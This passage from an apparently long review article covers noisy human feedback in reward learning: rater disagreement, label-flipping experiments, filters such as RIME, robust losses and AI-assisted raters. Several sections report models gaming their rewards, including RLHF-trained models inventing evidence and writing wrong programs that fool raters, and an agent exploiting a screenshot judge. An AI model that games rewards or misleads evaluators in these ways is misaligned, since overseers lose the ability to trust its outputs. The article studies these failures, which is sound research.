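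*TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of answers, compared with a usual range of 60% to 75%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations and raters' choices. They agreed with those choices 56.1% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its raters 63% of the time.

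| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Error rate, if all errors are random | Labels needed for each flawless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters (*TaP*) | about 80% | 11% | 1.7 |
| The same rater, three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 20% | 2.8 |
| HH-RLHF's researchers and raters (Wu) | 63% | 25% | 3.8 |
| New raters and the HH-RLHF labels (Wu) | 56% | 33% | 8.2 |

These error rates are higher than the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed in Atari, but the conversion counts every disagreement as a mistake. Two people may disagree because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one. Mistakes can also increase agreement if raters share them. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other over 90% of the time, more than people did, but this may be because they had similar biases.

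The retest three days later compared each rater only with their own earlier choices, so differences between people don't affect the result. Much of the inconsistency came from close calls. Raters chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Because there were so few comparisons, the overall figure of 68% could be off by about ten points either way.

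On some pairs, raters may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people may not really care about routine factual answers or greetings. Clearer instructions can help when the question is just vague. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), researchers told raters to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. All three raters then agreed about correctness on 75% of answers, up from 61%. If the disagreements were random slips, each rater's error rate would have fallen from about 15% to 9%.

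Wu also tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. After choosing an answer, raters explained their choice on a new page. In 200 cases, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Raters objected in only 9% of these cases. One rater chose an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment doesn't measure how many original choices were wrong, and some raters may have noticed the swap without saying so. But raters who defended an answer they had rejected probably didn't have a strong reason for their original choice.

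### Flipping labels on purpose

An early experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, suggested that language models tolerate a moderate number of errors. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but it made performance worse when the labels were completely random.

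Wang and colleagues ran a newer version of this test with two small language models, on conversations from HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. For each prompt, the starting model wrote 20 answers and the reward model picked one. GPT-5 then compared this answer with the starting model's default answer. If the reward model had learned nothing useful, its pick should win about half the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the reward model's pick won.

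| Model and task | Loss function | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversations | Ordinary | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversations | Corrected | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Corrected | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversations | Ordinary | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
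| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversations | Corrected | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | Ordinary | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | Corrected | 81.5 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

Flipping 20% of labels lowered the ordinary reward models' scores by two to eight points. The same error rate did more harm to the robot arm in Button Press, whose success rate fell to 22%. But the robot's test is harder, because the robot searches through millions of movements for whatever earns the most reward, while a reward model that chooses among 20 sensible answers has few chances to make a disastrous choice. The labels also contained mistakes before any were flipped. If 20% were already wrong, flipping 40% at random brought the total to 44%.

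Both Atari studies used the same corrected loss, apart from a constant. They assumed that 5% of labels were reversed, whereas Wang and colleagues tune the assumed error rate and allow much higher values.

Nobody knows the true error rate, but assuming too high a rate provably does no harm if raters would all choose the same answer when they made no mistakes. If people really are divided, a high assumed rate distorts the result. At an assumed rate of 40%, the loss treats any answer that wins at least 60% of the votes as certain to be better, so the reward model can't distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one.

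The same correction helped more in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama's win rate on conversations was 69.8% with ordinary DPO and 85.6% with the corrected version.

Wu's experiments show why the damage can escape notice. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on 160,800 comparisons, with up to half of the labels flipped. With 10% flipped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of test accuracy. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, because random errors compress the rewards even when the model still ranks the answers correctly. The more serious problem appeared when Wu used the models to pick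 the best of up to 64 answers. Judged by a reward model trained on the original labels, the picks improved less as the share of flipped labels rose. At 50% they were no better than random, yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that different types of error did similar harm at the same rate. Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, so the labels for those close calls were consistently wrong. Real raters are more likely to guess on such pairs, so some of their labels would still be right. Close calls are difficult for reward models in any case. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the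 models match people's ratings less well when answers are of similar quality or when people disagree about them.

Some researchers use a model to find the raters' mistakes. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's labels differed from 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the Reddit summaries. Training on the reversed labels improved results more than training on the originals. This suggests that the model corrected more errors than it introduced, though labels that follow one model's preferences may also be easier to learn.

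### When raters accept wrong answers

To find out whether training makes answers better or only more convincing, researchers need tasks with known answers, which can serve as a hidden score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers. In the second, the model wrote programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

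The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the programs. Readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

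For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Their raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

After training, raters approved more answers in all three experiments, while the share of correct answers barely rose. The table gives percentages before and after training. "Wrong answers accepted" is the share of wrong answers that raters judged to be right, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

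| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programs, reward for two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

In the first experiment, raters ended up wrong more often than they would have been by chance. They tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the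 first. Other models, trained on actual correctness, became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not be used to check its answers, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

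Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Even then, the reward didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, which it had done in the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn the right answers, but it doesn't fully explain why the model exploited the reward model.

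The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with human raters. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and allowed only short programs. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that it explains most of the effect. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text either.

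That defence is reasonable for some tasks but doesn't support a claim about all ordinary training. The raters in the study did accept more wrong answers, and the critique gives no reason to doubt those measurements. The change was caused by a reward that couldn't depend on the truth, the same weakness that the robot hand exploited when it blocked the camera. But if the evidence is available during training, being right may be the easiest way to earn approval.

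On easier material, too, approval can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a test about products for sale, training also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression.

### Training without human labels

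If raters can't judge an answer, one option is to train without them. Weak-to-strong training still relies on labels from a weaker teacher, but in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a language model label its own training data. Their method searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another. It assumes that the model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness from the text it was trained on.

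Consider the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", together with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. That rule still allows a mixture in which honesty is better than lying but cheating on tests is better than writing good code. The model, however, finds it easier to predict one label from the other if it marks both original claims as true. The method gives each set of labels the score

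α × (total log-probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. It begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, resolving contradictions as it goes. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor start.

On arithmetic problems, a model trained on its own labels reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, a model trained on its own labels reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for one trained on labels from individual people. Accuracy on this task was measured against the majority vote of four people, so the model trained on its own labels agreed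 with the group more often than the one trained on individual labels.

The researchers also chose a task at which language models beat people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on the raters. Five people got about 60% right on a sample of 100 pairs. The model reached about 80% when it learned from its own labels, the same as with correct ones. It did worse when it learned from the people's labels, so in this case rater error did limit the model.

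Finally, Wen and colleagues trained two chat assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one using a reward model based on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products, and the other using a reward model based only on the language model's own labels. The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. The scores came from another reward model, so they may not match users' preferences.

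The method can only bring out ideas that are already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by pretending to like only poems that mention the sun. The model had no way to know this, so its labels were no better than random guesses. The same would apply to any unusual preference a user or developer had. Wen and colleagues also say that people still have to decide which principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. The researchers can't fully rule out that the older models had seen some of the test answers during their original training.

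*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Many sets of labels may fit the available evidence, and choosing the one with the highest probability under the original model prevents overfitting. In this theory, the whole process is partly supervised because the model first learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. A misconception that runs through that text could therefore produce labels that are perfectly consistent with one another but wrong.

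### Tests, proofs and automatic judges

A program can check the answers to some tasks by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution, running code on test cases, or verifying each step of a formal proof. Such rewards serve the same purpose as game results did for AlphaGo Zero, and they don't depend on whether any person could have produced or judged the answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents have solved open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result even though no rater could have supplied it. Wen and colleagues, who trained models on labels the models generated themselves, point out that most tasks have no reward of this kind.

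A check also measures only what somebody built into it. The models that wrote misleading programs had learned from an automatic reward, not from human labels, and that reward relied on two easy tests, which can't establish that a program works. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. A proof checker checks steps much more strictly, but somebody still has to state the right theorem.

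The errors become more like a rater's when the checker is itself an AI model. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to carry out instructions on a computer by clicking and typing. A second model looked at the last screenshot and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Let *f* be the chance that this judge accepts a failure and *m* the chance that it misses a success. The average reward is then *f* for a failure and 1 − *m* for a success. Sumyk and Kosovan recover the true values of 0 and 1 with

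corrected reward = (judge's verdict − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*),

where the verdict is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They estimated *f* and *m* on separate tasks for which they knew the true results.

The judge was quite poor on Linux, where it missed about 52% of successes and accepted about 25% of failures. The correction therefore turns a verdict of success into a reward of about 3.3 and a verdict of failure into about −1.1. A real success receives 3.3 about 48% of the time and −1.1 about 52% of the time, which averages to 1. A real failure averages to 0. Like corrections for flipped labels, this correction adds chance variation.

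Without this training, success rates were 8.4% on macOS, 33.1% on Windows and 28.3% on Linux. Training a separate agent for each operating system on the judge's uncorrected verdicts raised the rates to 14.9%, 35.7% and 41.8%, and correcting the verdicts raised them further, to 20.3%, 44.2% and 43.2%. The uncorrected verdicts helped most on Linux, even though the judge was very unreliable there.

In theory, the correction shouldn't change which behaviour is best. If *f* and *m* are the same for everything the agent does, subtracting one constant and dividing by another leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this, and the gains probably came from practical effects on how the agent learns. The more serious danger is that the error rates change during training. If one kind of failure leaves a screen that looks finished, the agent can learn to produce it more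 often. A value of *f* measured beforehand would then be too low, and the correction would keep rewarding the failure. Sumyk and Kosovan list such changes among their method's limits and suggest estimating the error rates separately for different kinds of task.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can be mistaken even on questions with exact answers. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each typically taking a world expert about a day or less to solve. They had every problem end in a number or series of numbers that was hard to guess, and compared the answers with the experts' solutions. They avoided using a language model as a judge because it could have introduced its own errors.

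OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers checked these problems with the experts who had contributed them, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected the solutions, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A later check found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted the different versions that had appeared in the agents' answers.

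No model learned from the grades, so this concerns measurement and not training, but a wrong key still limits the measured score. If five of the 50 solutions had been wrong and nobody had noticed, an agent that solved every problem correctly would have scored 90%, and an agent that repeated the experts' mistakes would have scored higher. Chandra and colleagues found the errors because a strong agent disagreed with the key and someone checked, but they would have had no reason to check a wrong solution that matched the agent's answer.

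## What raises the limit when raters are poor?

A program can often find careless labels by checking which ones disagree with the rest, but this can't reveal a mistake that most raters make. Correcting a shared mistake requires a clearer question, a better view of the scene or some other outside information. If raters lack the skill to judge a task, a demonstration or an AI assistant may supply what they don't know. Researchers have tried several of these remedies with people, but they have used simulated raters to test most methods for handling careless labels.

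### Filtering suspect labels

A neural network trained on partly wrong labels tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise individual mistakes later. Until then, its predictions disagree more with wrong labels than with right ones. Cheng and colleagues based RIME, the filter that improved the robot arm's results in Button Press, on this difference. If the reward model gives the correct answer to every comparison a probability of at least 90%, every reversed label gets at most 10%, because the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 100%.

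For each label, RIME calculates −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's answer. If no correct label scores higher than ρ, every reversed label scores at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

In the example, ρ is 0.105, so reversed labels score at least 2.3. At each update, RIME takes these steps:

1. It sets a threshold at −ln ρ + ρ/2, where ρ is the highest score among the labels it trusted last time.
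2. It raises the threshold by a margin, because correct labels for new kinds of play can also have high scores. The margin is the standard deviation of the scores times a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training.
3. It keeps the labels below the threshold.
4. It reverses any label that scores above 6.9, which means that the reward model gave the rater's answer less than a 1 in 1,000 chance.
5. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels and leaves out the rest.

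The filter works badly if the reward model starts with random weights. PEBBLE, the method that RIME extends, has the agent explore before raters give any answers, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations. RIME uses this period to train the reward model to predict the exploration reward. In Walker, with 10% errors, the filter scored 688 without this preparation and 909 with it, compared with 749 for PEBBLE.

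The table compares the two methods. Walker and Quadruped scores are out of 1,000, and Button Press shows the percentage of successes.

| Task and number of labels | Wrong labels | PEBBLE | RIME | RIME with twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 10% | 749 | 909 | – |
| Walker, 500 | 20% | 490 | 806 | 894 |
| Walker, 500 | 30% | 230 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 10% | 292 | 484 | – |
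| Quadruped, 2,000 | 20% | 171 | 400 | 477 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 30% | 125 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 10% | 93 | 100 | – |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 20% | 22 | 92 | 93 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 30% | 18 | 39 | 80 |

In all three tasks, RIME with 20% errors did about as well as PEBBLE with 10%, or better. At 30%, the filter made no difference in Quadruped until the number of labels was doubled. With 30% errors and twice the labels, PEBBLE scored only 125 in Quadruped and 22% in Button Press, so extra labels alone would not have been enough.

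RIME also worked on comparisons from the five students who trained a one-legged robot to do backflips. With only 100 of these comparisons, the robot learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed one trained with PEBBLE. But some of the students' disagreements with the official reward may not have been mistakes, so the filter may have had fewer errors to correct.

The filter's advantage depends on how the mistakes are spread. When Li and colleagues tied simulated mistakes to features of the clips, methods without a filter did better than RIME in most settings. Some patterns are easy to filter, though. In Walker, RIME coped better when the mistakes fell on pairs of clips that differed greatly in the forces at the joints than when they were spread evenly.

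### Limiting the influence of each label

Another approach keeps every label but changes the loss so that a wrong one does less damage. The ordinary loss, −ln P, grows without limit as P approaches 0. The mean absolute error, 1 − P, can never exceed 1. A compromise between them starts from the fact that −ln P equals the endless sum

(1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …

and keeps only the first four terms, so that no label can cost more than 2.08.

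Cheng and colleagues tried these losses with a 30% error rate and the larger number of labels. In Walker, PEBBLE scored 431 with the ordinary loss, 453 with the absolute error and 548 with the four-term loss, compared with 741 for RIME. In Button Press, the absolute error worked better than the four-term loss, with 71% success against 36%.

Discarding the labels with the largest losses did nearly as well as RIME in Quadruped (295 against 301) and in Button Press (74% against 80%). However, the researchers had reversed 30% of the labels and set this method to discard up to that same share, which nobody would know with real raters.

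Newer methods vary these ideas. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists filters, redesigned networks, altered copies of existing data and cautious versions of direct preference optimisation. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) train a network to summarise the clips that raters preferred, then reward play that resembles the summary. One mislabelled clip presumably changes the summary only slightly. On recorded robot data with various error rates, their method gave more stable results than rival methods did.

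Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an opponent who sees each correct label and may reverse up to C of them over K games. A reversed label does the most harm in a situation that few other labels cover, because nothing outweighs it. Their method gives such comparisons less weight and fixes the weight before the label arrives. It judges an agent by its average result in its worst games, and the total shortfall grows roughly as

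√(K/α) + C/α,

where α is the share of games that count as the worst. If only the worst 10% count, the first term becomes about three times as large as when all games count, and the second becomes ten times as large. Wrong labels therefore matter more for an agent that has to avoid rare disasters. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the weights reduced the total shortfall.

If the share of wrong labels stays fixed, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall per game stops shrinking, as in Shi and colleagues' formula. The guarantee is therefore more useful against a few malicious labels than against raters who are consistently careless.

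### Rating one clip at a time

A rater comparing two clips can't say that both are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had people rate single clips instead, on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, adds up the reward model's outputs for each clip and ranks the totals from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips are rated 1, 2 and 0 but their totals rank 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. In practice R4 uses smoothed ranks, so a small change in the reward model produces a small change in the loss.

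Ratings can yield many comparisons at once. If a person sorts 100 clips into five equal classes, that orders 4,000 pairs. But putting a single clip in a badly wrong class can reverse the order of dozens of pairs.

With simulated raters, R4 reached higher final scores than four other methods in four of six robot tasks. Three of those methods learned from comparisons and had the same number of labels as R4, so their raters would have had to watch twice as many clips.

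Kharyal and colleagues then asked eight people to give 100 ratings each in one or both of two tasks, a robot arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged robot that hops. The raters used 4 to 12 classes, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar official rewards. Agents trained on these ratings still performed almost as well as agents trained on simulated ones. The raters also found the work easy, with an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

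These results don't show that ratings tolerate mistakes better than comparisons do. With human raters, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 only with an older rating method, and R4 did better. They also proved that R4's loss rules out exactly the reward functions that contradict the ratings, but the proof assumes that no rater puts a clip in the wrong class. In the first Atari study, people were more consistent when comparing clips than when rating them.

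### When most raters share the mistake

A filter such as RIME can only check whether labels agree with each other. Suppose 70% of Breakout raters prefer a clip of an ordinary return to one of tunnel play, and the other 30% correctly choose the tunnel. The reward model learns to expect the majority's answer, so the correct labels disagree more with its predictions and score 1.2, compared with 0.36 for the others. If RIME drops the correct labels, the remaining ones all favor the ordinary return, as they would after a majority vote, and the reward model becomes more certain. Once the model predicts less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rater will choose the tunnel, RIME reverses any new label that favors the tunnel.

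This could happen with real labels. In the robot-hand recordings where most human labels contradicted the true reward, a filter would tend to keep the contradicting labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also reports that, in Quadruped tasks with simulated mistakes, every method that learned from comparisons got worse as the error rate approached 50%.

A better view gives raters new information. People were misjudging whether a robot hand had really grasped an object, and thick white lines added to the view corrected the mistake by helping them judge. Voting or filtering could not have removed this mistake, but someone had to notice it before it could be fixed.

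Collecting new labels during training helps with loopholes that raters can recognise, but if the labels come from the same people, they reflect the same preferences. The Breakout contractors judged new clips throughout training, but their reward model still sometimes favoured dropping the ball.

Instructions can tell raters which outcomes matter most. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) had people judge an agent that tries to swing a pole upright and balance it. They told raters to look first at how high the pole had swung, and explained that a pole spinning in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Similar instructions for Breakout could have told raters whether breaking a brick counts for more than returning the ball. But Muslimani and Taylor gave everyone the same instructions, so their study doesn't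 show how much the instructions helped.

### Changing the question

Raters who want the right thing can still mislead an agent if they answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. Most algorithms assume that people compare the rewards collected within each clip, but people may compare how good the decisions were, which is what regret measures. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit whichever formula the algorithm used.

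They returned to the delivery van on a grid and tried three methods. One group of raters saw each clip's summed reward or its regret on the screen. Another group learned to calculate one of these numbers and practised with feedback. For a third group, they changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table compares each group with a control group.

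| Method | Formula | Raters | Did answers fit the formula better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
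| New question | Summed reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing raters the numbers worked well, but it has no practical use because it requires a program that already knows the true reward. Training raters is practical, but its results were uneven. People trained to judge by summed reward followed the formula closely, yet agents that learned from their preferences did worse than agents that learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the formula itself, since even perfect answers about summed reward can leave the best strategy unclear.

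When raters moved to a new task with a spaceship, the preferences of those who had learned to calculate regret no longer matched the regret formula any better than the control group's did. These raters also found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to sum rewards, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Untrained people already judged partly by regret, so training had less to change.

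Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that raters would consider where each path left the van. The answers moved significantly towards the regret formula, which was not the one the researchers had intended.

All the raters in these experiments had learned what the van earned for each event. The methods changed only how they turned those values into choices. A Breakout rater who believes that returning the ball matters more than breaking bricks could learn to calculate regret perfectly and still train the wrong behaviour.

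### Showing the agent how to play

Raters can tell that fetching a key is good, but comparing two short clips can't convey the long route to it. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Demonstrations supplied the route and stayed permanently in the agent's memory. Throughout training, the agent was penalized unless it valued the demonstrator's action above every other action by a set margin.

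Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. With these recordings, oracle labels and automatic labels, the agent scored 3,000 points. An agent trained on the game's score and the same recordings got 4,640, and the tester averaged 33,220. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly in games that needed them. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations did better with about 1,100 labels than agents without them did with 6,800.

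The same penalty does harm when the agent could outplay the demonstrator, as it did in Enduro, where the demonstrator drove poorly. Researchers therefore need to know how good the demonstrator is before deciding whether to keep the penalty. Ibarz and colleagues could tell from the game score, but a task like cleaning a table has no such score.

Demonstrations also didn't correct the raters' errors. Every agent in this study that learned from human labels had demonstrations too, but the one in Montezuma's Revenge still became passive because its raters had punished deaths.

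Examples of bad play are easier to get, since nobody has to play well. Muslimani and Taylor let a robot move at random for 50,000 steps, gave every step the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward model on this data before asking anyone for labels. A few of those steps may have deserved a higher reward, but the error is small when random play rarely achieves anything. With simulated raters, this pretraining significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and never significantly worsened it.

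They then tested it with 16 people, who each made only 40 or 48 comparisons between clips for each of two balancing tasks. In both tasks, the agents with the preparation did significantly better than PEBBLE in either their final score or their progress over the whole run. Like a demonstration, the preparation saves raters from teaching the obvious, but it doesn't show the agent what good play looks like.

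### AI assistance for raters

An AI system can also supply knowledge that raters lack. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fact-checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. A majority vote of people hired online judged 80.6% of the sentences correctly, and an AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% correctly. The system checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with its final verdict.

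On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then gave raters ten forms of help with the uncertain sentences. The best form, which showed only search results and quoted evidence, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they tended to follow its mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

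When raters defer to an AI, they share its mistakes instead of making independent ones. If every rater had followed the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences, the majority would have been right 60.5% of the time instead of 71.3%, and hiring more raters wouldn't have changed that. Deferring to the AI improves the labels when it is more accurate than people, but then the raters add nothing. Jain and colleagues mention one such case, CriticGPT, which points out flaws in AI answers. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

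As raters got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards an answer made them worse. Help that suits a beginner may therefore need to change or stop after a few sessions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes cases in which assistance went wrong. On one question, three people working alone all answered correctly within 80 seconds. Three others, who had an AI's help, took up to 347 seconds and all answered incorrectly, so they hadn't simply accepted a suggestion to save time. On another question, the right name came up in the first round of assistance but was dismissed by argument in the second. The researchers picked these cases because the effects were unusually large, so the cases don't show how often assistance does harm.

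Raters who appear to defer to an AI can also be exercising good judgment. In one case, raters seemed to rely too much on an AI's verdict that a transcript was suspicious, but when the researchers read the transcript, they found the data theft the AI had described. The official label differed from the AI's verdict, apparently because it recorded whether the theft succeeded.

### How many methods have met real raters?

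Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, published between 2012 and 2024. By their count, 22 of these, fewer than half, had tested their algorithms with people other than the researchers. They marked the study by Cheng and colleagues as untested, although five students took part in it. Correcting this brings the total to 23, or just over half. The review left out language models, purely theoretical work and papers that had appeared only as preprints.

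The tests with people were also fairly small. Of the 22 studies on the list, 18 gave the number of participants, and the median was 19. Only 41% of the 22 included non-experts, the raters whose mistakes these methods would most need to handle.

Simulated raters may be good enough for some purposes. Muslimani and Taylor got similar results from human and simulated raters in one of their two balancing tasks, and Kharyal and colleagues found the same with ratings. But Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that an agent could learn from a few dozen comparisons, and they cite recent work in which algorithms performed differently with human labels.

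The best filtering method could depend on whether raters' mistakes follow a pattern. RIME beat its rivals when mistakes were evenly spread but often lost to them when mistakes were patterned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes may differ from the simulated ones, and call for simulations closer to human error.
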